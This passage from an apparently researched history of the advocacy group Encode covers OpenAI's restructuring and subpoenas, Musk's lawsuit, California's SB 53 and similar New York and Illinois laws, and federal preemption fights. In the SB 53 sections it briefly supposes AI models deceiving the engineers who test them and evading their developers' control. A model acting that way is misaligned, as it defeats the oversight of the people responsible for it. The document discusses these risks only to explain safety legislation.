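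The opposition to the restructuring was broader than the coalition for SB 1047, but this is only modest evidence that Encode was a bridge organization, because the safety groups and the foundations mostly worked through separate letters and coalitions. They did share an opponent and some demands.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, crediting conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. In July, MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) called the full transition "now-abandoned". But OpenAI still planned to turn the subsidiary into a PBC and had not explained how much control the nonprofit would have over it.

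In August, the Midas Project, a watchdog group with one employee, organized another open letter about that uncertainty. Page listed Encode as a participant. The signers asked whether OpenAI would still have a legal duty to put its mission above profit, whether it would keep the caps on investors' returns, and whether it stood by the promise to assist a rival. More than 10,000 people signed.

### What OpenAI demanded from Encode

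In counterclaims filed against Musk on April 9, 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused him of trying to harm the company. It called his $97.4 billion offer to buy it that February a "sham bid" meant to disrupt its fundraising. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI also told the court that Musk had approached Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about helping to finance the bid. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent. In August the judge ruled that Musk had to face the counterclaims, Malay Mail (2025) reported, so OpenAI had a legal reason to ask who had worked with him.

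*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas that month, one on Encode and one on Calvin personally. The San Francisco Standard broke the story in September. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI wanted documents about Musk and Meta, but none existed in Encode's case.

Calvin gave the rest of his account on October 10, after Newsom had signed SB 53. He said he had waited because he wanted the debate to be about the bill, not a fight between Encode and OpenAI (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied by publishing the full list of requests, which thezvi transcribed. The table summarizes them.

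| No. | What OpenAI requested | Limited to Musk? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on any role Musk had in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Documents on his involvement in Encode's work concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | No, also the Future of Life Institute, Meta and Zuckerberg |
| 3 | Communications with any of them about OpenAI or the lawsuit | No, the same four |
| 4 | Documents on actual or possible donations, loans or investments from Musk | Yes |
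| 5 | Records identifying every funder of Encode, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | All documents on OpenAI's governance and any change to it | No |
| 7 | All documents on SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Documents on any coordination with Musk over the August open letter | Yes |
| 9 | All documents on the February 2025 bid or any other bid for OpenAI | No |

Requests 1, 4 and 8 fit the purpose OpenAI gave. Request 7 would have covered an email between two Encode employees about a clause in SB 53, even if it never mentioned Musk. Calvin said OpenAI was asking for his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. SB 53 protects AI workers who report dangers, so some of those people might have had good reason to keep their names from the company.

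### OpenAI's explanation and the replies

Kwon said Encode was one of the first outside groups to support Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. Kwon called subpoenas a routine way to gather facts in a lawsuit and said the word "all" was standard language that lawyers later negotiate down. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

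Kwon and Calvin also gave different accounts of the visit to Calvin's home. Kwon said deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that the delivery firm had called ahead to arrange a time. But Calvin said he was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him good night.

Encode denied any link to Musk. Calvin wrote that Musk had never funded the group, that he had nothing to do with SB 53, and that nobody at Encode had ever spoken to him. Encode's lawyers submitted a formal objection and handed over nothing. Calvin said OpenAI never answered the objection. Kwon said the two sides' lawyers had been in civil contact, and that Encode's side had denied that some documents existed and refused to respond to other requests. Both accounts could be true if the contact came before the objection.

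OpenAI could point to one indirect connection between Musk and Encode through the Future of Life Institute, which Musk gave $10 million in 2015 and Encode lists among its funders. That may explain why OpenAI included the institute in its requests, but a ten-year-old gift to a different charity is poor evidence that Musk was behind Encode's 2024 brief.

Page objected that Encode had already answered the question about money in the brief, by stating that nobody but Encode and its lawyers had paid for it and that no party's lawyers had written any of it. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Musk paid for the brief, but it doesn't show who paid for Encode's other work. A narrow question about gifts from Musk would have covered that, and request 4 already included one.

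Page also pointed out that LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had received subpoenas without filing any brief in the case. In a later post, Kwon justified the subpoenas more broadly, saying that several groups had campaigned against the restructuring after Musk sued, which raised questions about their funding and whether they were coordinating with him. But people had obvious reasons to oppose the restructuring without Musk's help. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, called skepticism about it the majority position in the AI safety community.

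The breadth of the requests is the best evidence for Calvin's charge that OpenAI used the lawsuit to intimidate its critics, but it doesn't prove intent. Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving this way. He also suggested an innocent explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That explanation is less convincing because Kwon defended the requests instead of disowning them.

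James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that small groups would run up large legal bills whether they searched their records or fought the subpoenas. He called the requests "chilling".

### Dissent inside OpenAI and the limits on discovery

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, made the sharpest criticism from inside the company. Writing in a personal capacity, and "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", he said of Calvin's account that "this doesn't seem great." He thought Musk was out to get OpenAI but that there was plenty of public material to fight him with. He also warned that the company could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy". Former insiders went further, including Helen Toner, who had left the board after the attempt to remove Altman. She praised some of OpenAI's safety work but condemned what she called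 "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

No judge appears to have ruled on Encode's objection, and Kwon wrote in October that discovery, the stage for gathering evidence, had closed. The court did limit OpenAI's discovery into Musk's bid, though. A judge who had allowed that discovery said in August that the court was reconsidering after "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on August 29 a magistrate judge ruled that further discovery into the bid, and any part Meta had played in it, had to wait. Request 9 and parts of requests 2 and 3 overlap with that subject. The ruling gives some support to the complaint that OpenAI was asking for too much, but it doesn't settle whether the company could ask Encode about SB 53.

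### What siding with Musk cost

Encode's support for part of Musk's motion affected how others described the group. Its press release mentioned Musk only in the name of the case, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Encode was "joining forces with Elon Musk". That was awkward for a group claiming to speak for the public, since Musk owned a rival AI company. OpenAI had also published emails showing that he knew of and supported a move to a for-profit structure, and Lovely thought this made him a far less sympathetic plaintiff.

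The brief also gave OpenAI its main public justification for the subpoena, but it may not have been the deciding factor. Field counted at least seven nonprofits that had disclosed subpoenas, including the San Francisco Foundation, which had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Encode's work on the open letter and SB 53 might have been enough to prompt a subpoena even without the brief.

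The financial cost was small because lawyers represented Encode for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project suffered more. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said every insurer he approached refused to cover its legal costs, at least one of them because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. For Encode, the greater burden probably fell on its three full-time employees, who had to deal with the subpoena while trying to pass a bill. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life.

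There is no sign that Encode lost an ally over the brief. Page, who had worked with several of the groups, said all the subpoenaed groups he knew of had publicly criticized Musk, so they were unlikely to think Encode was loyal to him because it supported one of his motions. Encode could have avoided being associated with Musk by making the same argument only to the attorneys general, as the San Francisco Foundation did. But a court hearing was less than three weeks away, and an injunction would have stopped the restructuring immediately.

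### The October 2025 settlement

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed its restructuring under terms agreed with the two attorneys general. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the new PBC's directors. The table compares the terms with what Encode had sought to protect.

| What Encode wanted to protect | Result |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit control over AGI | The foundation chooses the company's directors and holds 26% of its equity |
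| A duty to put the mission ahead of investors | Directors may consider only the mission on safety and security questions, but must balance interests on other matters |
| Emergency power over investors' equity | Ordinary stock replaced the capped-profit structure, but the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model |
| The promise to assist a safety-conscious rival | Not among the announced terms |

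In the earlier example of a six-month safety delay, the settlement preserves much of the old rule, because directors may not consider investors' $2 billion loss when deciding a safety question. But much depends on what they treat as a safety question. If they classified a choice as a business decision, they could make it partly on commercial grounds. They could do this when deciding whether to approve a cheap product for schools or how much of the company's computing power to use for safety research.

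The other weakness is that some directors may have to oversee their own decisions. The terms require at least two of the foundation's directors, including the head of the safety committee, to stay off the company's board, but most of the others can sit on both. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* describes the two boards as largely overlapping and quotes Bell's complaint that the organizations are "tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles." A director who serves on both boards might have to halt, for the foundation, a release that he or she had approved for the company.

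The new structure was a clear improvement on the plan Encode opposed in December 2024. The nonprofit kept control it would have lost, and the rule on safety decisions answers much of Encode's objection to a PBC. But the new structure was a retreat from the old one, because investors' profits no longer have a cap and their interests count in most decisions.

Encode can fairly claim to have been part of the pressure that improved the plan. It helped with the brief, the Not For Private Gain letter and the August letter, and when OpenAI reversed course, it credited civic leaders as well as the attorneys general. But the attorneys general had the legal power to extract concessions, and they had begun their reviews before Encode filed anything. Former employees, foundations, labor groups and Musk also opposed the plan. The evidence does not show that any particular term came from Encode, or that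 the result would have been worse without it.

### The trial of Musk's lawsuit

Musk's case continued after the settlement. In April 2026, weeks before the trial, Kwon asked both attorneys general to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). OpenAI was still presenting the fight over its structure as a competitor's attempt to take control.

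The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the cutoff dates for his three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, and the jury decided that any harm to him had occurred before those dates. He did not sue until 2024. The verdict was advisory, so the judge could have rejected it, but she adopted it and dismissed the case.

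OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, said the quick verdict showed that the lawsuit had been contrived after the fact to sabotage a competitor. Musk called the verdict a technicality, and he was right in the narrow sense that the jury decided when he should have sued, not whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) notes that the court therefore did not have to fully examine whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments.

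Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. Such appeals often take more than a year, so a decision before the end of 2026 would be unusually fast. His company xAI has already taken a separate case to the same court, accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centers. Even if Musk loses, the attorneys general can still enforce the terms that OpenAI accepted in October 2025, because their authority does not depend on his donations.

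## 2025 and 2026: state frontier laws and the fight over preemption

While Encode was fighting OpenAI's restructuring, it was also pushing again for a frontier safety law in California. In January 2025 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, and that September it became the first state law on frontier safety. New York and Illinois soon passed similar laws. Over the same period Encode fought federal proposals to block state AI laws, which frontier safety and civil-rights groups both opposed.

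### How a whistleblower bill became a transparency law

After he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a working group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Wiener introduced SB 53 before the group answered. In the spring of 2025, the new bill contained only two parts of the vetoed one, protection for whistleblowers and the plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) received no timely letters against it before the April hearing, and the full Senate later passed it 37–0.

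Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. They argued that AI companies' employees would probably be the first to learn of a danger, but their contracts often forbade them to talk about it. California already protected workers who reported illegal acts, but few laws applied to frontier AI, so an employee might discover a grave risk without finding any violation to report.

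The working group's final report, published in June, recommended a policy of "trust but verify," in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders can check what they say. Wiener then added disclosure duties to SB 53. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) compared developers assessing themselves to students grading their own exams, and in July the committee strengthened the bill by adding yearly outside audits and setting the size of the fines, which Wiener's draft had left open.

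Opposition grew as the bill expanded. Chamber of Progress, an industry group that had opposed SB 1047, said developers would have to prioritize planning for speculative misuse over demonstrable harms. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies warned that publishing detailed security practices would be almost like a bank posting its camera locations online. On September 5, Wiener cut or weakened several provisions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes before a second hearing six days later. The table shows what happened to some of SB 1047's main rules.

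| Rule | SB 1047 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 after September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | Allowed, but the developer had to publish its reasons | Allowed, with a published summary of risk assessments |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer had to disclose whether it had one | No specific rule |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
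| Highest fine | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | $10 million for the worst repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |

Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety rules and the state can fine it for breaking them, so vague rules are less risky for the company than precise ones. The July version of the bill required auditors to check compliance and report any rules too unclear to assess. The final law has no audit requirement, so the pressure to be precise has to come from the attorney general, the press and competitors.

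The definition of a reportable incident also narrowed. Under the July version, a developer would have had to report within 15 days if hackers copied a frontier model's weights. Under the final version, such a theft counts only if it results in death or injury, and by then it may be too late to contain the stolen copy.

Encode and its partners won SB 53 by giving up the central rule of SB 1047, which would have stopped a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 makes companies describe their precautions but sets no minimum standard for them. In backing SB 1047, the groups had already accepted less than the license that Encode requested from Congress in 2023.

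### What SB 53 requires of developers

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its requirements apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

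The main duties are as follows:

1. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The document explains how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside evaluators. The company must review the framework at least once a year.
2. When it releases a new model, every covered developer must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments.
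3. A large developer must regularly send the state Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company. The default schedule is every three months.
4. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
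5. A developer may not punish employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

Summaries of the law differ on whether the last protection covers contractors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says it does, but the September committee analysis says the amendments removed contractors and left outside testers and auditors unprotected.

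The duty to report on internal use is one of the law's more important innovations, because a model can cause harm before its release, for example by deceiving the engineers testing it or helping an employee steal data. SB 1047 had addressed this danger by requiring safeguards during training. SB 53 gives the state information about the period before release but no power to stop the work.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed SB 53. It told the committee that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. If the leading companies already publish safety plans and test results, the law changes little in the short run. But companies can abandon voluntary practices when competition increases, and Anthropic argued that without a law, developers might have growing reasons to do so.

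The trade groups' best objection was to the lighter requirements for smaller developers. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose influential models had shown that a company doesn't need enormous resources to compete. Newsom's working group had itself cautioned against rules based on a developer's size. A developer with $400 million in revenue could train a model above the computing threshold without having to publish a safety framework, although it would still have to report incidents. The Legislature left this gap to avoid burdening smaller companies, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

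Their objection that a company might pay $1 million for a paperwork error was weaker. That is the maximum penalty, the amount depends on how serious the violation is, and $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still considering SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that lawmakers amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum fines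 by 90%.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law goes significantly further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit. California had dropped the same requirement ten months earlier, and Illinois's will take effect two years sooner than California's would have.

The table compares the three laws. Its Illinois figures come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

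| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those using more than 10^26 operations in training; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar definitions; same revenue threshold for additional duties | Similar definitions; same revenue threshold for large developers |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
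| Outside audits | None | None | Yearly from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties a year later |

Encode's part in these laws is much clearer in California than in New York or Illinois. All three committee analyses of SB 53 list it as a sponsor, so the Legislature recognized its role while it was considering the bill. Encode makes the looser claim that it "helped pass" the other two laws. The evidence for this comes mainly from its own website, which also says that Encode appeared beside Governor Pritzker at the Illinois signing. That suggests the governor's office regarded Encode as a supporter, but it doesn't show that the group wrote or changed any of the bill. In New York and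 Illinois a bill's sponsors are legislators, so the lack of a formal listing there doesn't count against Encode.

Encode's influence through the text of California's law is easier to trace. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as built on "the same core regulatory template," which California enacted first. Legislators in New York and Illinois were therefore copying much of a bill Encode sponsored, whether or not the group did anything in those states.

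Like SB 1047, the three laws do not deal with algorithmic justice. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) draws the same contrast for SB 315.

California's SB 53 also preempts local rules on frontier models, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Illinois's SB 315 preempts local regulation of AI. Encode Justice's members had pursued bans on facial recognition through city governments in 2021. California's restriction is too narrow to affect such bans, but if courts read Illinois's broadly, it could make a local ban on an AI surveillance tool harder to pass. Few frontier safety groups would miss the power to pass local bans, but it has been one of the most useful for people campaigning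 against police surveillance.

### The September 2025 letter

On September 24, 2025, five days before Newsom signed SB 53, Encode (2025) and Design It For Us, a youth-led group that campaigns for safer social media, urged him in a letter to approve it. Another 21 organizations signed the letter. Roughly two-thirds of the 23 signers work mainly on children, young people or the harms of social media, including Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action and Suicide Awareness Voices of Education. Most of the others work on privacy, consumer protection or the power of technology companies, including the Center for Digital Democracy, the Public Interest Privacy Center and Tech Oversight California.

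The signers argued that policymakers had failed to act when social media was new and that young people had been harmed as a result. The companies behind social media, they wrote, were now leading the race to build advanced AI and were putting it into services that millions of young people already used. They argued that with protections like those in SB 53, Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, the whistleblowers who exposed Meta's harms to teenagers, could have come forward years earlier.

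The comparison with social media is a good argument for making companies disclose what they know before the harm is widespread. Social media companies had internal research on their effects that legislators could not see, and the same could happen with AI. The comparison also gives parents a reason to care about a bill that might otherwise seem remote.

But SB 53 would not have helped much with the harms the signers described. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Depression and addiction among millions of users over many years would probably not meet it. An AI company employee with evidence that a chatbot was making teenagers suicidal would have no protection under SB 53 unless the evidence also revealed a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's disclosure rules. Béjar was a consultant for Meta when he raised his later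 warnings, and the September amendments had removed contractors from the bill.

Much of the letter came from an earlier argument for the bill. Its account of how SB 53 followed the working group's report repeats, nearly word for word, a letter that the Secure AI Project and its allies had sent the Assembly committee in July. It even says that companies would report incidents to the attorney general, although the amended bill sent those reports to the Office of Emergency Services. Encode and Design It For Us had added a child-safety introduction to a frontier safety argument. Coalitions often work this way, but the reuse suggests that the new partners were supporting a bill that other people had designed.

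No well-known civil-rights or criminal-justice organization signed the letter. The ACLU and the Algorithmic Justice League, Encode's partners in 2021, did not sign. Neither did the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, whose head had signed AI 2030, or Human Rights Watch, which campaigned against Proposition 25. They may not have been asked, since Encode chose a comparison with social media and it would have been odd for these groups to make it.

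### Child safety as the second cause

The wider list of supporters changed in the same way. The committee's July analysis listed 40 entries in support of SB 53, and its September analysis listed 56, including three for Encode under different names. Of the 16 new supporters, 11 later signed the September letter. Most of the late growth in support therefore came from groups concerned with children, online harms and privacy.

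A few supporters worked on issues closer to Encode's original cause. Oakland Privacy, which campaigns against surveillance, had backed the bill since April. TechEquity Action, which works on technology's effects on workers and housing, also supported it, as did the California Federation of Labor Unions and the Service Employees International Union's California branch. But the best-known algorithmic-justice groups were missing from this list, as they had been from the list for SB 1047.

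In Encode's work on SB 53, child safety had largely replaced algorithmic justice as the group's second cause. Both causes address harms that people already suffer, and advocates of both distrust large technology companies. Child safety also has wider political appeal, since a Republican legislator who doubts that software discriminates by race may still worry about a 13-year-old's conversations with a chatbot.

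The two causes can also conflict. Laws to protect children often require platforms to check users' ages or inspect what they send, and opponents of surveillance dislike both. Encode had already faced a similar conflict when EFF objected to the removal rules in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A partnership with child-safety groups therefore can't replace one with the groups that fought bail algorithms and facial recognition.

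Encode's position on bills against algorithmic discrimination is hard to establish. Bauer-Kahan carried a new bill on automated decisions, AB 1018, in the same session as SB 53, so Encode had an opportunity to support one. As of August 2026, the wins on Encode's website include three frontier laws, a deepfake law and military AI policy, but no law against algorithmic discrimination. The list shows what Encode wanted to be known for, but it leaves out bills that failed, and Encode may have supported some of those.

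### The ten-year moratorium

While Wiener was rewriting SB 53, Congress nearly made it unenforceable. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill by a single vote. One section would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models or automated decision systems. It had exceptions, including one for laws that treat AI like any other technology, but it would have created no federal safety rules to replace the state laws.

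The section was broad enough to threaten both kinds of law, including Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and the RAISE Act. Its definition of an automated decision system included statistical tools that produce a score to influence a human decision, which could cover a hiring program or even a bail algorithm of the kind Encode Justice had opposed in 2020. People who disagreed about which danger mattered more could agree that states should be free to address either.

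According to a press release from Encode (2025), the group led five open letters against the moratorium in a month and a half, representing more than 150 organizations and 850 parents. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, separately gathered more than 100 organizations for its own letter, including the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights group. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors also objected.

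In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money to help it qualify for the budget process. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about her state's protections for musicians and children. In late June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on children's online safety and the use of people's likenesses, as long as those laws did not burden AI too heavily.

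The compromise could have divided the coalition, because child-safety groups could have accepted it to protect many of their own laws, leaving the laws on discrimination and frontier models unprotected. Many of these groups instead objected that the exemption was too weak, and Blackburn withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. That majority was larger than the moratorium's original opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once the deal collapsed.

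Encode calls its role "instrumental," which is plausible but hard to verify. It clearly did a lot of organizing in a short time, and its 850 parents were the kind of constituents a senator like Blackburn would notice. But Republican governors probably had more influence over Republican senators than a small advocacy group did. The evidence supports calling Encode one of the coalition's main organizers, but it doesn't show that Encode caused the result.

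Encode writes on its website that the moratorium was meant to restrict "states' rights to act on AI." The phrase "states' rights" appeals to conservatives who distrust federal power. Many civil-rights advocates associate it with the defense of segregation and have spent decades seeking stronger federal protection. They objected to the moratorium because states had passed useful protections and Congress was offering none to replace them.

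### The executive order and narrower preemption

Republican leaders tried again that fall, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill. They dropped the idea in early December after objections from both parties. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order on preemption. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard."

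An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Trump used this one to create a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from them. In the order, he criticized Colorado's discrimination law by name, claiming it might force AI models to give false answers. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law to override state ones, with an exception for child safety.

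States continued to legislate after the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following spring with bipartisan support. In 2026 the administration kept pressing for a single federal law, but Congress had not enacted one as of early July. Encode wrote on its website in August that it still ran the coalition against congressional attempts to block state laws.

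The exception for child safety would be a harder test than the moratorium was, because it could satisfy some of the groups that would fight a broader ban. Congress could also enact a national version of SB 53 and, in exchange, block all other state rules on AI. A frontier safety group might gain more than it lost, because the federal law would cover developers in every state, but groups opposing algorithmic discrimination would lose Colorado's law and get nothing in return.

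Encode has not ruled out every kind of federal preemption. During the debate over SB 1047, Gandhi told House members that Congress could override the bill by writing a better law. This is a reasonable position, but members of the coalition would define "better" differently. Encode would be choosing frontier safety over algorithmic justice if it accepted a federal frontier law that overrode state anti-discrimination laws. Rejecting such a law, when doing so would hurt frontier safety, would be a sacrifice for algorithmic justice of a kind Encode has not made so far.

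### The argument about a patchwork of state laws

Supporters of preemption point out that AI companies sell the same models across the country. If every state writes its own rules, a company has to track 50 sets of definitions, deadlines and regulators. Large companies can more easily pay lawyers to do this than small ones can. The strictest state may also set policy for the whole country, since a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state. Texans would then live under rules made by California legislators they didn't elect. In his order, Trump described this worry as a future with "50 discordant" state standards.

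Some supporters of state laws share part of this concern. Anthropic told California legislators that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington." Levi and colleagues, who advise companies on complying with such laws, say the Illinois act adds to an emerging patchwork.

For frontier laws, the strongest reply is that the states have mostly copied one another. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says California, New York and Illinois have created "what is essentially a national framework." Suppose a developer discovers on Monday that its model has been deceiving its engineers in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, though nobody is in immediate danger. California would allow 15 days to report this, while New York and Illinois would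 allow 72 hours. Reporting to all three states by Wednesday would meet every deadline.

Small companies also avoid most of the burden, because the main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. SB 53 even allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law or guidance document that is at least as strict on incident reporting, so that a company could meet California's requirement by following the federal one.

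The three laws still differ. Only Illinois requires audits, the reports go to different agencies, and New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules that the other states might not follow. The laws are similar partly because Hochul insisted on changing New York's, and a fourth state could still pass a different kind of law.

The patchwork argument is more serious for laws against algorithmic discrimination. These laws can apply to thousands of employers, landlords and lenders, and states differ on which decisions are covered and what counts as unfair treatment. A small company that sells hiring software may face conflicting requirements without a legal department. Civil-rights groups can reply that employers already deal with different state laws on wages and discrimination, and that a uniform rule is worth having only if it protects people at least as well as the state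 laws do. But they can't claim that the states have already settled on a common standard, as Encode can about frontier laws.

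## Membership, money and self-description, 2020 to 2026

High school students ran Encode's 2020 campaign against Proposition 25 in their spare time. By 2025, when Encode was fighting for state laws on frontier AI, it had paid staff, registered lobbyists and an address in downtown Washington. It had also dropped "Justice" from its name, found new donors and begun to describe itself differently.

### From student volunteers to paid staff

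The counts below come from Metz, The Williams Record, the Politico and Bulletin articles that Encode Justice reprinted, Encode's court brief, Calvin's account of the subpoena, and Encode's August 2026 home page.

| Date | Size | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2020 | Revanur and 15 other volunteers | Mostly her own school |
| Fall 2021 | About 250 volunteers | More than 35 states and 25 countries |
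| May 2023 | 600 students | 30 countries (Politico) or 40 (The Williams Record) |
| Around the start of 2024 | 900 students | 30 countries |
| December 2024 | More than 1,000 volunteers | 40 countries |
| Fall 2025 | Three full-time employees | Not stated |
| August 2026 | Ten named staff | Seven in Washington, the others in San Francisco, Sacramento and Boston |

The membership figures come from the group itself. Press accounts don't explain what made someone a member, so the figures may include both students who ran a chapter every week and students who had filled in a form once. InfluenceWatch's figures for October 2023, more than 40 states and more than 30 countries, also conflict with The Williams Record, which may have mistaken states for countries. But rapid growth is plausible, since recruiting online cost little and the group absorbed Data4Humanity, a smaller student organization,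 in 2021.

Volunteers did nearly all of Encode's work in its early years. The executive team in 2021 had 15 students, 12 of them in high school. Kashyap Rajesh, a sophomore in Illinois, coordinated the chapters, which worked in pairs to hold town halls and run email and phone campaigns. By the group's count, its school workshops had reached more than 15,000 students by April 2023, five times as many as in the fall of 2021. That spring, Revanur told Politico that the group expected to expand direct action "because we have youth on the ground."

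By August 2026, Encode no longer presented itself as a network of chapters. On its home page, it introduced "a small advocacy team" of ten people: a president, two co-executive directors, two lawyers, a director of California policy, three policy advisors and an operations associate. None of their titles referred to members, chapters or education. Visitors could use a contact form to ask about getting involved, but Encode didn't mention any existing volunteers there or explain what had happened to the chapters. Some may have closed as their leaders graduated, and others may still meet.

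Its federal lobbying shows one reason to prefer a professional staff. For April through June 2025, Encode AI Corporation (2025), as the group is legally known, reported $50,000 in lobbying expenses and named Gandhi and Billen as its lobbyists. They worked on the state-law moratorium, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the annual defense bill. Their work on the defense bill covered AI reliability research at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and rules to reduce the risk of weapons of mass destruction in some military purchasing. Students can phone voters in the evening, but following a defense bill through Congress is much harder to fit around classes. Student chapters are better suited to working with city councils and school boards, where Encode Justice had done much of its work on surveillance.

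The report is also rare evidence of the group's priorities that doesn't come from its own publicity, because federal law requires lobbyists to disclose the issues they work on. The only bill Encode listed under criminal justice, the category closest to its original cause, was the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It listed no work on discrimination or surveillance. The report covers only three months of federal lobbying, in the middle of the fight over the moratorium, so it doesn't rule out such work at other times or in the states.

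### The change of name

Revanur chose the name "Encode Justice." Around the start of 2024, she told Drollette that she could have picked a name that expressed a very negative view of technology, but wanted one that called for building justice into systems from the beginning. She thought the name still had "as much meaning all these years later."

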